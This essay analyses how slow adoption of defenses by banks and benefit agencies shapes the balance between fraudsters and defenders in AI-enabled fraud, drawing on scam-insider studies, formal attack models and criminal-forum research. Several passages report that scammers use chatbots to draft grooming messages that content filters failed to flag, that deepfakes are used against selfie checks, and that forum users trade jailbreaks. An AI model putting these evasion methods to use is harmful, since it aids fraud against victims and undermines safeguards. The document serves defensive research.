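# How Institutional Adoption Lag Shapes the Offense-Defense Balance in AI-Enabled Fraud

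## AI-enabled fraud, the institutions it targets and the meaning of adoption lag

AI-enabled fraud is deception for money in which artificial intelligence produces or runs part of the scheme, such as a cloned voice, a forged document or a scam conversation. Much of it depends on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code. Deepfakes are AI-generated audio, images or video that imitate a real person or present a convincing fictional one. The targets include banks, government agencies that pay benefits, and individuals, who often send the money themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the misuse of AI for scams is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

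Defenders use AI too. In September 2026, Chad Bungard, an official at the US Social Security Administration's watchdog office, said that government and criminals were both looking to AI (Graham, 2026, *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). But a bank has to buy a defense, review it and connect it to its other systems, while a fraudster can, at least in principle, start using a tool on the day it becomes useful. A group's adoption lag is the time from when a capability becomes available to when the group uses it in routine operations. Whether the difference in lags gives fraudsters a lasting advantage depends a good deal on how a fraud unfolds and who can interrupt it.

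Payment fraud falls into two legal categories, depending on whether the account holder approved the payment. In unauthorized fraud, a thief makes the payment without the account holder's approval, for example by using stolen card details or taking over an account. In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, the fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body of British banks, divides APP fraud further. In "malicious redirection", a criminal supplies different account details to someone who means to pay a legitimate recipient, such as a house buyer paying a solicitor. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster.

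The boundary between authorized and unauthorized fraud is less clear than the definitions suggest. A thief who tricks a customer into sharing a one-time passcode (the short code a bank sends to confirm a login or payment) and then spends the money commits unauthorized fraud, even though the customer was deceived as personally as a victim of authorized fraud. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) relays feedback from banks that newer scams blur the line further.

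### A payment scam, from greeting to cash-out

Romance-baiting is a scam in which a stranger builds an intimate friendship by text message and then steers the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of these scams in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom the syndicates had forced to work. The paper divides the scam into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) derives nearly the same stages from confirmed fraud cases.

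In the Hook, a worker sends a "wrong number" text or a greeting from a dating profile, asks about the target's job, city and investment experience, and drops anyone who looks poor or skeptical. AI can write endless variations of the greeting in any language. The social media platform or the phone network could stop the scam at this stage by removing the fake profile or blocking the message. They have little time to do so, because the worker soon moves promising targets to an encrypted app, where the platform's moderators can't see the conversation.

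The Line consists of weeks or months of daily messages. All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onward reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers paste in the victim's messages to get a draft reply or a translation, or have ChatGPT rewrite their own rough text in the voice of, for example, an upper-class professional. They use face-swapping software for the occasional video call. Hardly anyone outside the conversation can intervene at this point. The AI provider could in theory, but a request for help with a warm, attentive reply looks harmless, and the three content filters the researchers tried flagged none of the scam dialogues.

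In the Sinker, a senior operator takes over and gets the victim onto a fraudulent investment site. (A trafficking victim reported hearing that a replica site costs a little over $200.) The victim sees early gains, may withdraw some money, and then sends larger sums until their money or trust runs out. Insiders said syndicates keep people in charge at this stage because one mistake can waste weeks of grooming.

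The victim's bank also gets its first view of the fraud at this stage, but it sees little. A payee check, which compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, can catch a redirected payment. It does little against a malicious payee, since the victim intends to pay that account. UK Finance adds that people who believe in an investment tend to proceed regardless of warnings, and that small early payments make the later large ones look less unusual. The bank can still hold the transfer and question the customer, and the receiving bank can freeze the account if it acts before the money moves on.

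In *Victim as a Service* (2025), researchers had an AI system pose as "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer. A scammer greeted Jason on Truth Social on day 0, moved the conversation to another app within five days, and began working toward a cash-out around days 10 to 12. For more than a week, no bank would have had a payment to examine.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line. If AI replaces labor in this business, it will mostly do so in stages that banks cannot observe.

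### A false benefit claim

Fraud against a benefit agency can succeed without any conversation. *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic*, by the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a US federal oversight body, reviews 45 cases from 2020. In 35 of them, the fraudsters filed under stolen identities. In the largest case, near Atlanta, a healthcare worker sold patients' personal details to the rest of the ring.

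A fraudster who has a victim's name, birth date and Social Security number may open a deposit account as the victim. Zeltser points out in *Unemployment fraud and identity theft* that opening the account triggers no credit check, so a frozen credit file does not prevent it. The fraudster then fills in the state's online claim form. In the first months of the pandemic program for self-employed workers, claimants could certify for themselves that the pandemic had put them out of work. The state paid into a bank account or mailed a prepaid debit card to an address the claimant chose. A money mule, someone who passes on stolen funds knowingly or not, moved the money out.

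The scheme makes money by filing many claims. The US Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (DOL-OIG, 2022) described a gang that allegedly filed nearly 1,000 claims in the names of more than 800 people. The gang sought about $20 million and obtained about $4.3 million.

An agency can try to stop such a claim by verifying the claimant's identity or comparing claims across states (one fraudster used a single stolen identity in nine states). But the federal department had no power to make states use the shared matching databases, and a state that found a problem with a claim had about a week to resolve it before it had to pay. Many states also ran legacy systems, which are old software or hardware that an institution still depends on and finds hard to change. The bank that receives the benefit also has a chance to stop the fraud. SentiLink's *How fraudsters are stealing so much unemployment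 insurance money*, a blog post by a seller of identity checks, recommends stricter verification when someone opens the account and a comparison of the beneficiary's name with the account holder's.

AI can forge supporting documents, invent a synthetic identity from real and made-up details, or produce a face for a video check. In 2020, before generative AI reached the general public, thieves needed only stolen data and a web form to claim unemployment benefits. AI probably matters most to this kind of fraud once an agency adds checks that stolen data alone can't pass, and some agencies have been slow to add them. In June 2026 the Labor Department was still blaming outdated technology and weak identity verification in state programs, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026). The department gave few details, and California's governor disputed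 the charge.

### The layers of defense

A fraudster must pass several checks to reach the money, and each tests something different. At account opening, a bank or agency compares an identity document with its records and often with a selfie. In the UK Finance report, the makers of two fraud-detection products describe criminals who try to defeat this check with deepfakes and "selfie injections", in which a fabricated image replaces the live camera picture. At login, the bank asks for a password or passcode and may also check the device and how the person types or swipes. Passcodes fail when the customer reads them out to a caller, though they seem to have lowered the average loss per case.

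Transaction scoring uses software to estimate how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. The simplest version is a fixed rule. In the early 1990s, Mellon Bank's system flagged any credit card account with more than four transactions in a day, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. The rule produced up to 1,000 flags a day, and staff made about 150 calls a day to cardholders, but they found only one fraud a week. Mellon then installed a neural network, a machine-learning model that learns patterns from past normal and fraudulent activity. Daily flags fell to about 400 and calls to about 120, and investigators found four frauds a day.

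Banks were using AI against fraud some thirty years before generative AI became a consumer product. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* dates the company's Falcon network for card fraud to 1992. American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported that 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers were using the software by the time its then owner was preparing it for the year 2000. That is fairly quick for large banks. Issuers held the transaction data themselves, and the systems typically paid for themselves within a year, according to a vendor and bank officials who had bought them. Banks are therefore not always slow to adopt, and their speed may depend heavily on who loses the money and who can see the fraud.

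The Federal Reserve's *Transforming Fraud Detection with Generative AI* describes the tools banks have added since. Graph analytics maps links between people and accounts, which can expose a fraud ring even when each payment looks normal. Generative AI summarizes cases for investigators and reads messages for signs of a scam. Banks use these tools alongside the older rules and models, and they have to connect and check each one they add.

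### Slow adoption and slow response

Writers on fraud often say that defenders are "too slow", which can refer to either adoption lag or response latency. Adoption lag lasts months or years. Response latency is the time an institution needs to react to one suspicious payment or claim, and it ranges from seconds to days.

Mellon's case shows both adoption lag and response latency. Falcon's maker estimated that installing a neural network took 30 to 60 days, though Mellon had bought a competitor's system. Installation is one part of adoption lag, which also includes the time before a bank decides to buy and the time it spends on model risk management, the rules and reviews it uses to check a model before and during use. Mellon's response latency, the time a flagged account waited for an investigator, fell from 11 days to two under the new system. Either delay can be short while the other is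 long, as when a bank with the newest software leaves its alerts in a queue.

Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, write that "latency has replaced model accuracy as the primary vulnerability". They mean a delay of minutes, since by their account older wire fraud took two to three days and deepfake schemes often finish in under 90 minutes. But they also blame slow governance, and their remedy is a 90-day program for installing AI tools. The 90 days are adoption time, whereas the program's target of deciding on a flagged payment in under 15 minutes, down from hours, is for response time.

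The remedy depends on which delay is at issue. A bank can gain time to respond by slowing the payment down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) mentions human approvals, throttled transfers and account lock-outs, and Jagtiani and colleagues recommend calling the requester back on a number already on file, which they expect to add about three minutes. But banks have no similar way to delay the fraudsters' next tool, especially if it is an open-weight model, an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

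### The attack window and the hypothesis

The offense-defense balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, trace the term to military studies. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other senses, including political stability and the extent of damage, and questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favors overall. The cost sense is workable for fraud because both sides spend money to gain or keep money.

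Murphy and Stone object that cost comparisons assume the defender actually invests, and many organizations hardly do. This objection applies directly to banks and agencies. A cheap and effective defense can shift the balance toward defenders in theory while attackers keep succeeding against everyone who has not installed it.

The attack window is the period in which attackers use a capability and the targeted institution has not yet deployed a working defense. The idea builds on earlier work in computer security. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) tracked intrusions through a flaw in phf, a common web server program. The flaw became public in February 1996, and a fix followed within weeks. A ready-made attack script appeared in June, but reported intrusions rose sharply only in August and continued until November 1998. The data include only intrusions that victims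 chose to report, so they give a rough picture. Even so, they suggest that defenders were years late in installing the fix and that most attackers took about six months to exploit the flaw. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh also say that cautious organizations are right to test a fix before installing it, so some of the delay was useful.

Unlike in this case, a fix for fraud may not exist. Suppose a voice-cloning tool comes out in January and fraudsters use it routinely from July. A reliable detector goes on sale the following January, and a bank has it running 18 months later. The attack window lasts 24 months, but only the last 18 are the bank's adoption lag, because no reliable detector was on sale during the first six.

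The hypothesis that institutional adoption lag favors fraudsters can now take a form that evidence could contradict. For a given kind of fraud, four things have to hold together:

1. Attackers adopt sooner. Fraudsters must have the capability in routine use before the institution has its defense running. This can fail: insiders told Gressel and colleagues that full automation had not arrived mainly because trafficked workers still cost less than access to AI models.
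2. A working defense exists. If no tool or procedure reliably stops the fraud, faster purchasing would only get the bank a bad product earlier.
3. The institution is the party able to deploy it. UK Finance reports that 66% of APP cases begin online and another 17% through telecoms, where a platform or phone company may hold the better defense. (Banks want those companies to share the cost of fraud, so their trade body has an interest in the point.)
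4. Losses rise in the meantime, and rise more where the defense is missing than where it is in place.

The fourth condition is the hardest to check. Total losses can grow because people make more payments or report more crimes, or because criminals switch from one scheme to another. A fair test would compare similar institutions over the same months, some with the defense and some without. Even then, the dates of losses can mislead, because UK Finance counts a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment or romance scams may take years to realize they were defrauded.

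## Models of attacker speed and defender delay

Most formal models of attack and defense come from military strategy and computer security. They usually describe how much each side spends, or how fast each side acts once an attack is under way. They rarely cover fraud, and almost none include a term for adoption lag. They are still useful because they make it fairly clear what would have to be true for slowness to hurt an institution. Some of their assumptions hold for false benefit claims but not for romance scams.

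### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when attackers and defenders both double their effort, the two increases often don't cancel out. In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, rising investment on both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

The software model is the easier one to follow. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender, searching independently, finds and fixes D. Only the flaws that the defender missed are of any use to the attacker, so the expected number of usable flaws (as long as neither side's total exceeds N) is:

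usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. The attacker benefits at low effort because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but at high effort the defender has fixed nearly all of them.

The defender's late advantage depends on the ability to cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defense as a counterexample, because each interceptor has a limited chance of hitting its missile and nobody can launch enough interceptors to stop every missile. Doubling the number of missiles and interceptors then doubles the number of missiles that get through.

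Scam calls look more like the missiles than like the software flaws. If a bank's checks stop nine scam payments in ten, doubling both the attempts and the checking will still double the number of successful scams. This is an extrapolation, since Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other social engineering (attacks that trick people) to future work. In a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they add that scaling arguments work best when a technology supplies more of something that already exists. They consider new forms of attack, such as phishing, harder to predict because both sides have to learn the tactics by trial and error. More scam texts would be an increase in an existing form of attack, but a convincing voice clone that can hold a live conversation is arguably a new one.

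The model also has only one round, in which both sides apply all their effort at once, so it cannot represent a defender who acts late. One can add the delay by hand. If there are ten flaws and each side finds five, the attacker has an expected 2.5 usable flaws. Suppose a new search tool then lets its user find nine. When only the attacker has adopted it, the expected number rises to 4.5. Once the defender adopts it too, the number falls to 0.9. The defender ends up better off than before the tool came out, but the attacker does best in the period between the two adoptions, and the total harm depends on how long that period lasts.

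### Defenders who do not catch up

All of this assumes that the defender eventually buys the tool. Murphy and Stone think the assumption is reasonable for companies like Google and wrong for most others. They call the others "trailing-edge organizations", firms that run legacy systems, understaff their security teams and install fixes late. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

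Such neglect can be a sensible gamble. Attackers have needed skilled people for most steps of an attack, and there are far fewer of those people than vulnerable companies, so most of those companies are never attacked. Murphy and Stone argue that AI changes this calculation even if a company's defenses stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on a small firm brings in $500 on average but takes $2,000 of skilled labor, so nobody attempts it. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the same firm becomes worth attacking.

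The firm may then try to catch up, but Murphy and Stone expect this to take months or years, and longer if many firms compete for scarce security staff at once. Their main case is Equifax, the American credit bureau. Years before its 2017 breach, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and keep a proper inventory of its systems. In March 2017 a flaw in a common web framework became public, and Equifax patched the systems it knew about within days. It missed one old application, which was a failure of adoption. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the intrusion, a delay that counts as response latency.

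I think the cost argument also applies well to fraud, as long as we allow that the neglected target is often a person. Cheaper conversation would make it worth pursuing some people whom romance-baiting workers now drop as too poor or too skeptical.

But the cost does not fall to zero. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether language models will run a marketplace scam, points out that an AI scammer uses tokens (the units of text that AI providers charge for) in every conversation. Forced labor in the scam compounds has so far cost even less, so the threshold may move later for fraud than it did for hacking.

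The description of institutions fits some targets much better than others. Large banks employ round-the-clock security teams and have bought fraud software for decades. A state unemployment office with an old claims system is much more like Equifax. Murphy and Stone also observe that firms underinvest partly because much of the harm from a breach falls on customers. A bank that does not have to refund scam victims is in a similar position.

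### The ratio of defensive to offensive speed

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University models an attacker who has to get past n defenses in a row. Each defense takes an average time τ (tau) to overcome, during which the defender has a chance of noticing the attacker at a constant rate λ (lambda). The product λτ is the ratio of defensive to offensive speed, or the number of times the defender could expect to catch the attacker in the time it takes to beat one defense. Detection is usually faster than the attack when λτ is above one and slower when it is below one.

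A single attempt gets past all n defenses unnoticed with probability e^(−λτn). If attackers make N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

Suppose attackers make ten attempts and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.8, perhaps because a new tool has made them somewhat faster.

| Number of defenses | Chance of a breach at ratio 1 | Chance of a breach at ratio 0.8 |
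|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.3% |

With three defenses, the slip adds 21 percentage points to the chance of a breach. With ten, it multiplies the chance about sevenfold, but the chance remains tiny. In absolute terms, then, small changes in the ratio matter most when defenses are few. If both sides speed up equally, the ratio stays the same and attackers only fit in more attempts, which a few extra defenses can offset. At a ratio of 1, about 21 defenses hold the chance of any breach to one in a thousand against a million attempts, and about 35 do so against a trillion.

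The speeds in this formula describe a single attack, so they correspond to response latency. Adoption lag affects the ratio indirectly. When attackers have a tool that shortens τ and the bank is still running last year's detection, the ratio stays low until the bank installs something better. An institution with only two or three checks between a claimant and the money is badly exposed during each month of that delay.

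The formula also assumes that every attempt is independent, so attackers learn nothing from failing. Lohn drops this assumption later in the paper. Suppose each of ten defenses stops 95% of new attempts. If attempts are independent, attackers would need about ten trillion tries to beat all ten at once. If attackers remember what worked and a beaten defense stays beaten, they would fail only about 190 times before beating all ten. The defender still has some protection in this version, because each try could get the attacker caught, and the defender then repairs every broken defense. I think slow institutions are most exposed at this repair step. If a bank discovers that fraudsters have learned to pass its selfie check, and a new check takes a year of purchasing and review, the defense stays broken for that year even though the bank knows about it.

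Faster response is worth paying for even when it does not deter attackers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) examines a defender who can spend on finding weaknesses, responding to break-ins, or both. It finds that when attacks are very cheap, the best plan puts all the additional money into response. In one such case, the expected time under compromise falls from 0.79 to 0.30 (in the model's own units), and the defender's total cost, including the extra spending, falls from 6.57 to 4.10. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) shows that dividing a fixed budget correctly between finding flaws and patching them lets the defender withstand more attackers.

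### Quality standards that bind one side

Defenders adopt AI tools late partly because they need them to work reliably. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that there are no standard quality-assurance methods for AI tools, which makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in sectors where reliability is essential. Attackers don't face this constraint. The passage is about cyberattacks, and that part of the report excludes attacks that rely purely on social engineering, so applying it to fraud is an inference, though it seems a safe one. A fraudster whose cloned voice fails on nine calls out of ten loses little beyond those calls, but a bank would be in serious trouble if its detector wrongly blocked one customer in ten.

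Without accepted tests, buyers also have trouble telling good products from bad ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which deepfake detectors performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual benchmarks. A bank that spends six months running its own trial of such a tool therefore has a reason for the delay.

Lohn's longer survey, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists reliability and bureaucracy as separate burdens on the defender. It cites the faulty CrowdStrike security update that grounded airlines in 2024 as an example of a reliability problem. Bureaucracy covers purchasing rules, hiring, and the approvals that staff need before they can act. Where these processes limit how fast defenders can adopt new tools, the survey argues, faster technical progress helps attackers more, since only they can use it immediately. Institutions could remove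 some of this delay, for example by automatically approving new versions of an approved product, but they would then be relying on the vendor not to release a faulty update.

Some evidence suggests that the need for reliability does not by itself put defenders at a disadvantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked one another's servers while keeping their own running. It found no statistically significant difference between attack and defense when a defense counted as successful only if it also kept the service available, though this does not show that the two were equal. Both sides had their tools from the start, and neither had to get a purchase approved. If the result holds elsewhere, it suggests that any advantage attackers have comes more from defenders' delay in deploying tools than from the technology itself.

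### A deceived person cannot be patched

In hacking, a fix permanently closes a flaw on every machine that installs it, so a defender can run out of flaws to fix. Fixes work similarly against fraud when the target is a system. A benefit agency that starts matching claims against other states' records blocks a method of fraud for every claim it receives, and a bank can replace a selfie check that deepfakes get past. The models apply reasonably well to false claims, forged documents and account takeovers, and so does the idea that an institution loses money while it waits to install a fix.

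Authorized push payment fraud exploits the victim's trust. A bank can warn a customer, but the warning's effect fades and doesn't protect the next customer. The bank has no finite list of flaws to fix. Adopting defenses faster helps only to the extent that there are defenses available to adopt.

Dependence on people slows attackers too. Lohn's survey notes that an attack campaign remains slow if any part of it does. In romance-baiting, AI can draft a reply in a second, but the victim still takes weeks to trust a stranger. The gain from AI should therefore come mostly from running more conversations at once, which a model built around the speed of each attack will tend to miss.

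Even if victims stay as trusting as ever, defenders can attack the accounts scammers need to receive money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models AI decoys that pose as victims and keep a scammer talking until they learn the mule account or cryptocurrency wallet, which they can then report. Mule accounts are much easier to count and close than lapses in victims' judgment are to count and prevent. Scammers can try to recognize decoys and withhold their accounts, so the paper models the interaction as a contest over each other's resources.

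A decoy run by one bank will often reveal an account at another, so the method is fully effective only if banks share what they learn. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, reaches a related conclusion about cybersecurity, that an attacker gains nothing from having many lines of attack if what a defender learns from one fully informs its detection on all the others. Bono also argues, outside the formal model, that organizations will spend too much on private defenses, which mainly push attackers toward someone else, and too little on shared information. If that is right, a bank could reduce its losses by shortening its own adoption lag while total fraud barely changed.

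### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A new capability, such as a voice clone that passes a bank's phone checks, becomes available in month 0. Fraudsters use it routinely from month 3, and the bank has a working defense in month 21. During this 18-month attack window, the capability adds $2 million a month to losses, for a total of $36 million.

If this happened once, it would be painful but temporary. Bono's model leads to much the same view: a defender who invests late pays for it in the meantime, but as long as the contest has a single equilibrium, the two sides settle into the same long-run position as if the defender had moved early. That model describes one race, though, and fraudsters keep getting new tools. Suppose a comparable capability arrives every 12 months, and both sides take as long as before to adopt each one. Windows of 18 months that start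 every 12 months overlap, so on average 1.5 of them are open at any time, and losses run at $3 million a month for as long as the pattern continues. In general:

average monthly loss = monthly loss per window × (defender lag − attacker lag) / months between new capabilities

If the bank cuts its lag from 21 months to 9, each window shrinks to 6 months. The average number of windows open at once falls to 0.5, and losses fall to $1 million a month.

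An adoption lag can therefore give attackers a lasting advantage even if the bank closes every window. No lag is safe in itself, because losses also depend on how often new capabilities arrive. If they came every 6 months, the bank with a 21-month lag would lose $6 million a month, and it would have to cut its lag to 12 months just to return to $3 million. The attackers' lag matters equally, since each month that fraudsters take to learn a tool reduces the cost of its window by $2 million. The 3 months assumed here may well be too short, given the evidence from criminal forums on how quickly fraudsters adopt AI.

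The calculation so far has assumed a perfect defense. Suppose instead that the defense stops only 40% of the loss, so that $1.2 million a month continues after the bank installs it. As new capabilities arrived, these remaining losses would keep adding up unless older capabilities eventually stopped being useful. So assume that each capability stays useful to fraudsters for 36 months, and that a new one still arrives every 12 months.

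| Bank's adoption lag | Monthly loss if the defense stops everything | Monthly loss if the defense stops 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 21 months | $3.0 million | $4.8 million |
| 9 months | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |

Adopting a year sooner saves $2 million a month, or two-thirds of the loss, with the perfect defense and $0.8 million, about a sixth, with the weak one. Bono's "adversarial discount" would reduce the savings further, because attackers target whatever defenders have deployed, so a tool that stops 40% in its first month may stop less by its twelfth.

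Under the same assumptions, waiting for a better defense can reduce total losses. A defense that stops everything but arrives in month 21 leaves $36 million of losses over the life of one capability, compared with $48 million for one that stops 40% and arrives in month 9. The early defense would have to stop 60% to match the later one. A bank that installs the weak defense first and replaces it later loses only $26.4 million, provided it can afford both and the first purchase doesn't delay the second. The value of a long review therefore depends largely on whether the defense improves during those months or the paperwork just sits unprocessed.

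One weakness of the example is that it treats the whole $2 million as extra loss, money that fraudsters would not otherwise have stolen. If half of it comes from gangs that dropped an older scheme to take up the new one, every figure above halves.

### Slowing the payment down

A defender can also slow down the transaction. In Lohn's formula, λ, τ and n appear only as a product, so doubling the time an attack takes has the same effect as doubling the number of defenses. The institution with three defenses and a ratio of 0.8 faced a 61% chance of a breach. If it doubles the time an attacker needs at each step, by holding transfers or waiting for human approval, the chance falls to about 8%. This requires no new AI tool, and the institution can often start while the better detector is still in review.

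This is a serious objection to the idea that adoption lag decides the outcome. In the worked example, a hold that stopped half the extra losses from the first month of the window would save $18 million without shortening the lag. Attackers have no obvious way to make the bank act faster, except by getting the victim to pressure it.

A delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the fraud during that time. If the detection rate λ is close to zero, multiplying the delay τ achieves very little. When a criminal uses a stolen identity or a hijacked account, a day's hold gives the real owner time to see an alert and object. With a malicious payee, the account holder is the one requesting the payment and may assure the bank that the investment is genuine. The hold then works only if the bank uses the time to find out something the customer doesn't know, such as a report from another bank about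 the receiving account.

Delaying payments also inconveniences honest customers, and payment-delay policies have begun to show how much delay they will tolerate. Benefit agencies may have less freedom to delay because they have payment deadlines.

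## Evidence from criminal forums on how fast fraudsters adopt AI

Fraudsters trade methods, stolen data and complaints in date-stamped posts on online forums, so forums give a fairly good record of when criminals became interested in AI. They are a poorer guide to when criminals started using it, since people who discuss a tool may never use it, and some criminals may use AI without posting about it. Even so, most of the forum evidence suggests that fraudsters take longer to adopt AI than the three-month attacker lag in the worked example.

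### AI on the Dread forum

Dread is an English-language forum, laid out like Reddit, that users reach through Tor, a network that hides their location. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of Dread's fraud communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. It sorts the communities into six stages of fraud and searches the text for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT" (a chatbot sold to criminals).

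| Stage | What the communities discuss | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, refund scams | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake IDs and forgeries | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

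AI comes up in only 0.30% of the content, but mentions rose steeply after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. There were 83 mentions in the 58 months before the release and 1,019 afterwards. Sundriyal and colleagues divide the later figure by 35 months and report a 20.3-fold rise in the monthly rate, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months, which makes the rise about 18.7-fold. A bigger limitation is that these figures are counts rather than shares of total activity. Activity in the nine communities ranged from about 250 to 7,500 items a month, so part of the rise may come from changes in how busy the forum was.

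Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has saturated the communities that build knowledge (the first three stages) and left the operational ones largely untouched. The table supports a narrower claim, that hackers discuss AI far more than everyone else does. The hacking community alone accounts for 62% of the mentions. Without it, AI appears in 0.14% of the content on card data and fraud methods, and in 0.11% of the content on forgery, banks and laundering. Forgers mention AI about as often as people discussing fraud methods do.

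The study also reports delays. The bank-targeting community first mentioned AI in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the laundering community in February 2025, after 27 months. But these dates rest on three and five items, and a small community will often be late to mention anything. If three mentions fell at random across the 38 months, the first 18 would be empty about 15% of the time. For the launderers, the chance of 27 empty months is only about 0.2%, so their delay looks more real. (All five of their mentions are comments, though, and if several came from one thread the calculation overstates the case.)

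### What forum users do with AI

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) read conversations to see what people use AI for, which word counts can't show. They searched a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts and messages for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "model", and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 10, 2025. Software grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

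The method of selecting threads affected the findings. An AI classifier mostly selected long threads about writing code with AI, but random samples showed that other uses were far more common.

Hughes and colleagues found most of the adoption in schemes that criminals had already automated. Forum users generate text for websites built to rank high on Google and collect advertising money. One described copying listings of local doctors and having a language model turn them into sentences, so that the pages wouldn't look thin to the ad platform. Others run social media bots or write cheap e-books. Many of these schemes earn a few hundred dollars a week at most, and people still do a lot of editing by hand. The schemes mostly exploit search engines and ad platforms, so this early adoption is weak evidence about the pressure on banks.

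Romance fraud is more relevant here. In early 2025, a seller of faked intimate content described answering customers in a cloned voice and using live deepfake video calls only for the few who demanded more proof. But other users described problems. Some said a complicated question exposes the bot, and some complained that potential victims now turn to chatbots for romance or have grown wary of automated messages. A few were returning to slower, more personal conversations at higher prices. Posts about deepfakes in commercial fraud were mostly speculation and news stories.

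Beginners got little out of AI. They could already buy or download ready-made scripts, and those who tried to write malicious code with a chatbot often couldn't tell what was wrong with the result. Chatbots built for criminals also disappointed them. The apparent developers of one much-publicized product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

A smaller study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), points the same way but gives more hints of what was coming. It analyzed 163 conversations on 21 forums from January to July 2025 and placed criminal AI use at the "experimental curiosity stage", with a small core of innovators still arguing over which tools to use and what for. It found more promise for AI in scams than in malware. In April 2025, a Dread user was building an AI cold caller and asking how to make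 it respond faster. In May, 29 months after ChatGPT's release, a seller on another forum offered a system that would phone victims and persuade them to reveal their one-time passcodes. The advertisement shows that the seller expected demand, but not that the system worked or that anyone bought it.

Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that Dupont expects fraudsters to profit from AI sooner than malware writers will.

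Some of this is already out of date. Hughes and colleagues extended their sample to July 10, 2026, and found that forum users had adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers from January, at about the same time as legitimate software firms. Skilled users still benefited most. Forum users mostly used agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for dull administrative work and managing bots. There was also noticeably more discussion of phone farms, which are banks of real phones that help bots get around limits on how many accounts one device can run.

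Criminals can evidently adopt AI as quickly as ordinary businesses when a mainstream product meets their needs with little adaptation. A long lag among attackers in 2023 or 2024 may partly reflect how limited the tools were then.

### Why fraudsters hesitate

Fraudsters don't have a procurement department, but they do have reasons to wait.

One obstacle to fraudsters' use of AI is developers' safeguards. Forum users share jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. From late 2024 they increasingly complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues argue that even imperfect safeguards add enough cost and difficulty to hold back large-scale use, although they won't stop a determined criminal.

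Safeguards plausibly slow criminals' use of AI for malware, but they are much less likely to slow its use for scam conversations, because those requests look harmless. They may therefore delay scammers least at the stages where scammers have the most work for AI to do.

Distrust slows adoption too. Dupont and colleagues found users warning each other that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and that the seller of a criminal AI tool could build in a backdoor and take whatever the buyer stole. They counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 threads, 21 of which were mentioned only once or twice. Many were poor or were scams. Fraudsters, like banks shopping for deepfake detectors, have trouble telling which products work, and fraudsters can't sue the vendor.

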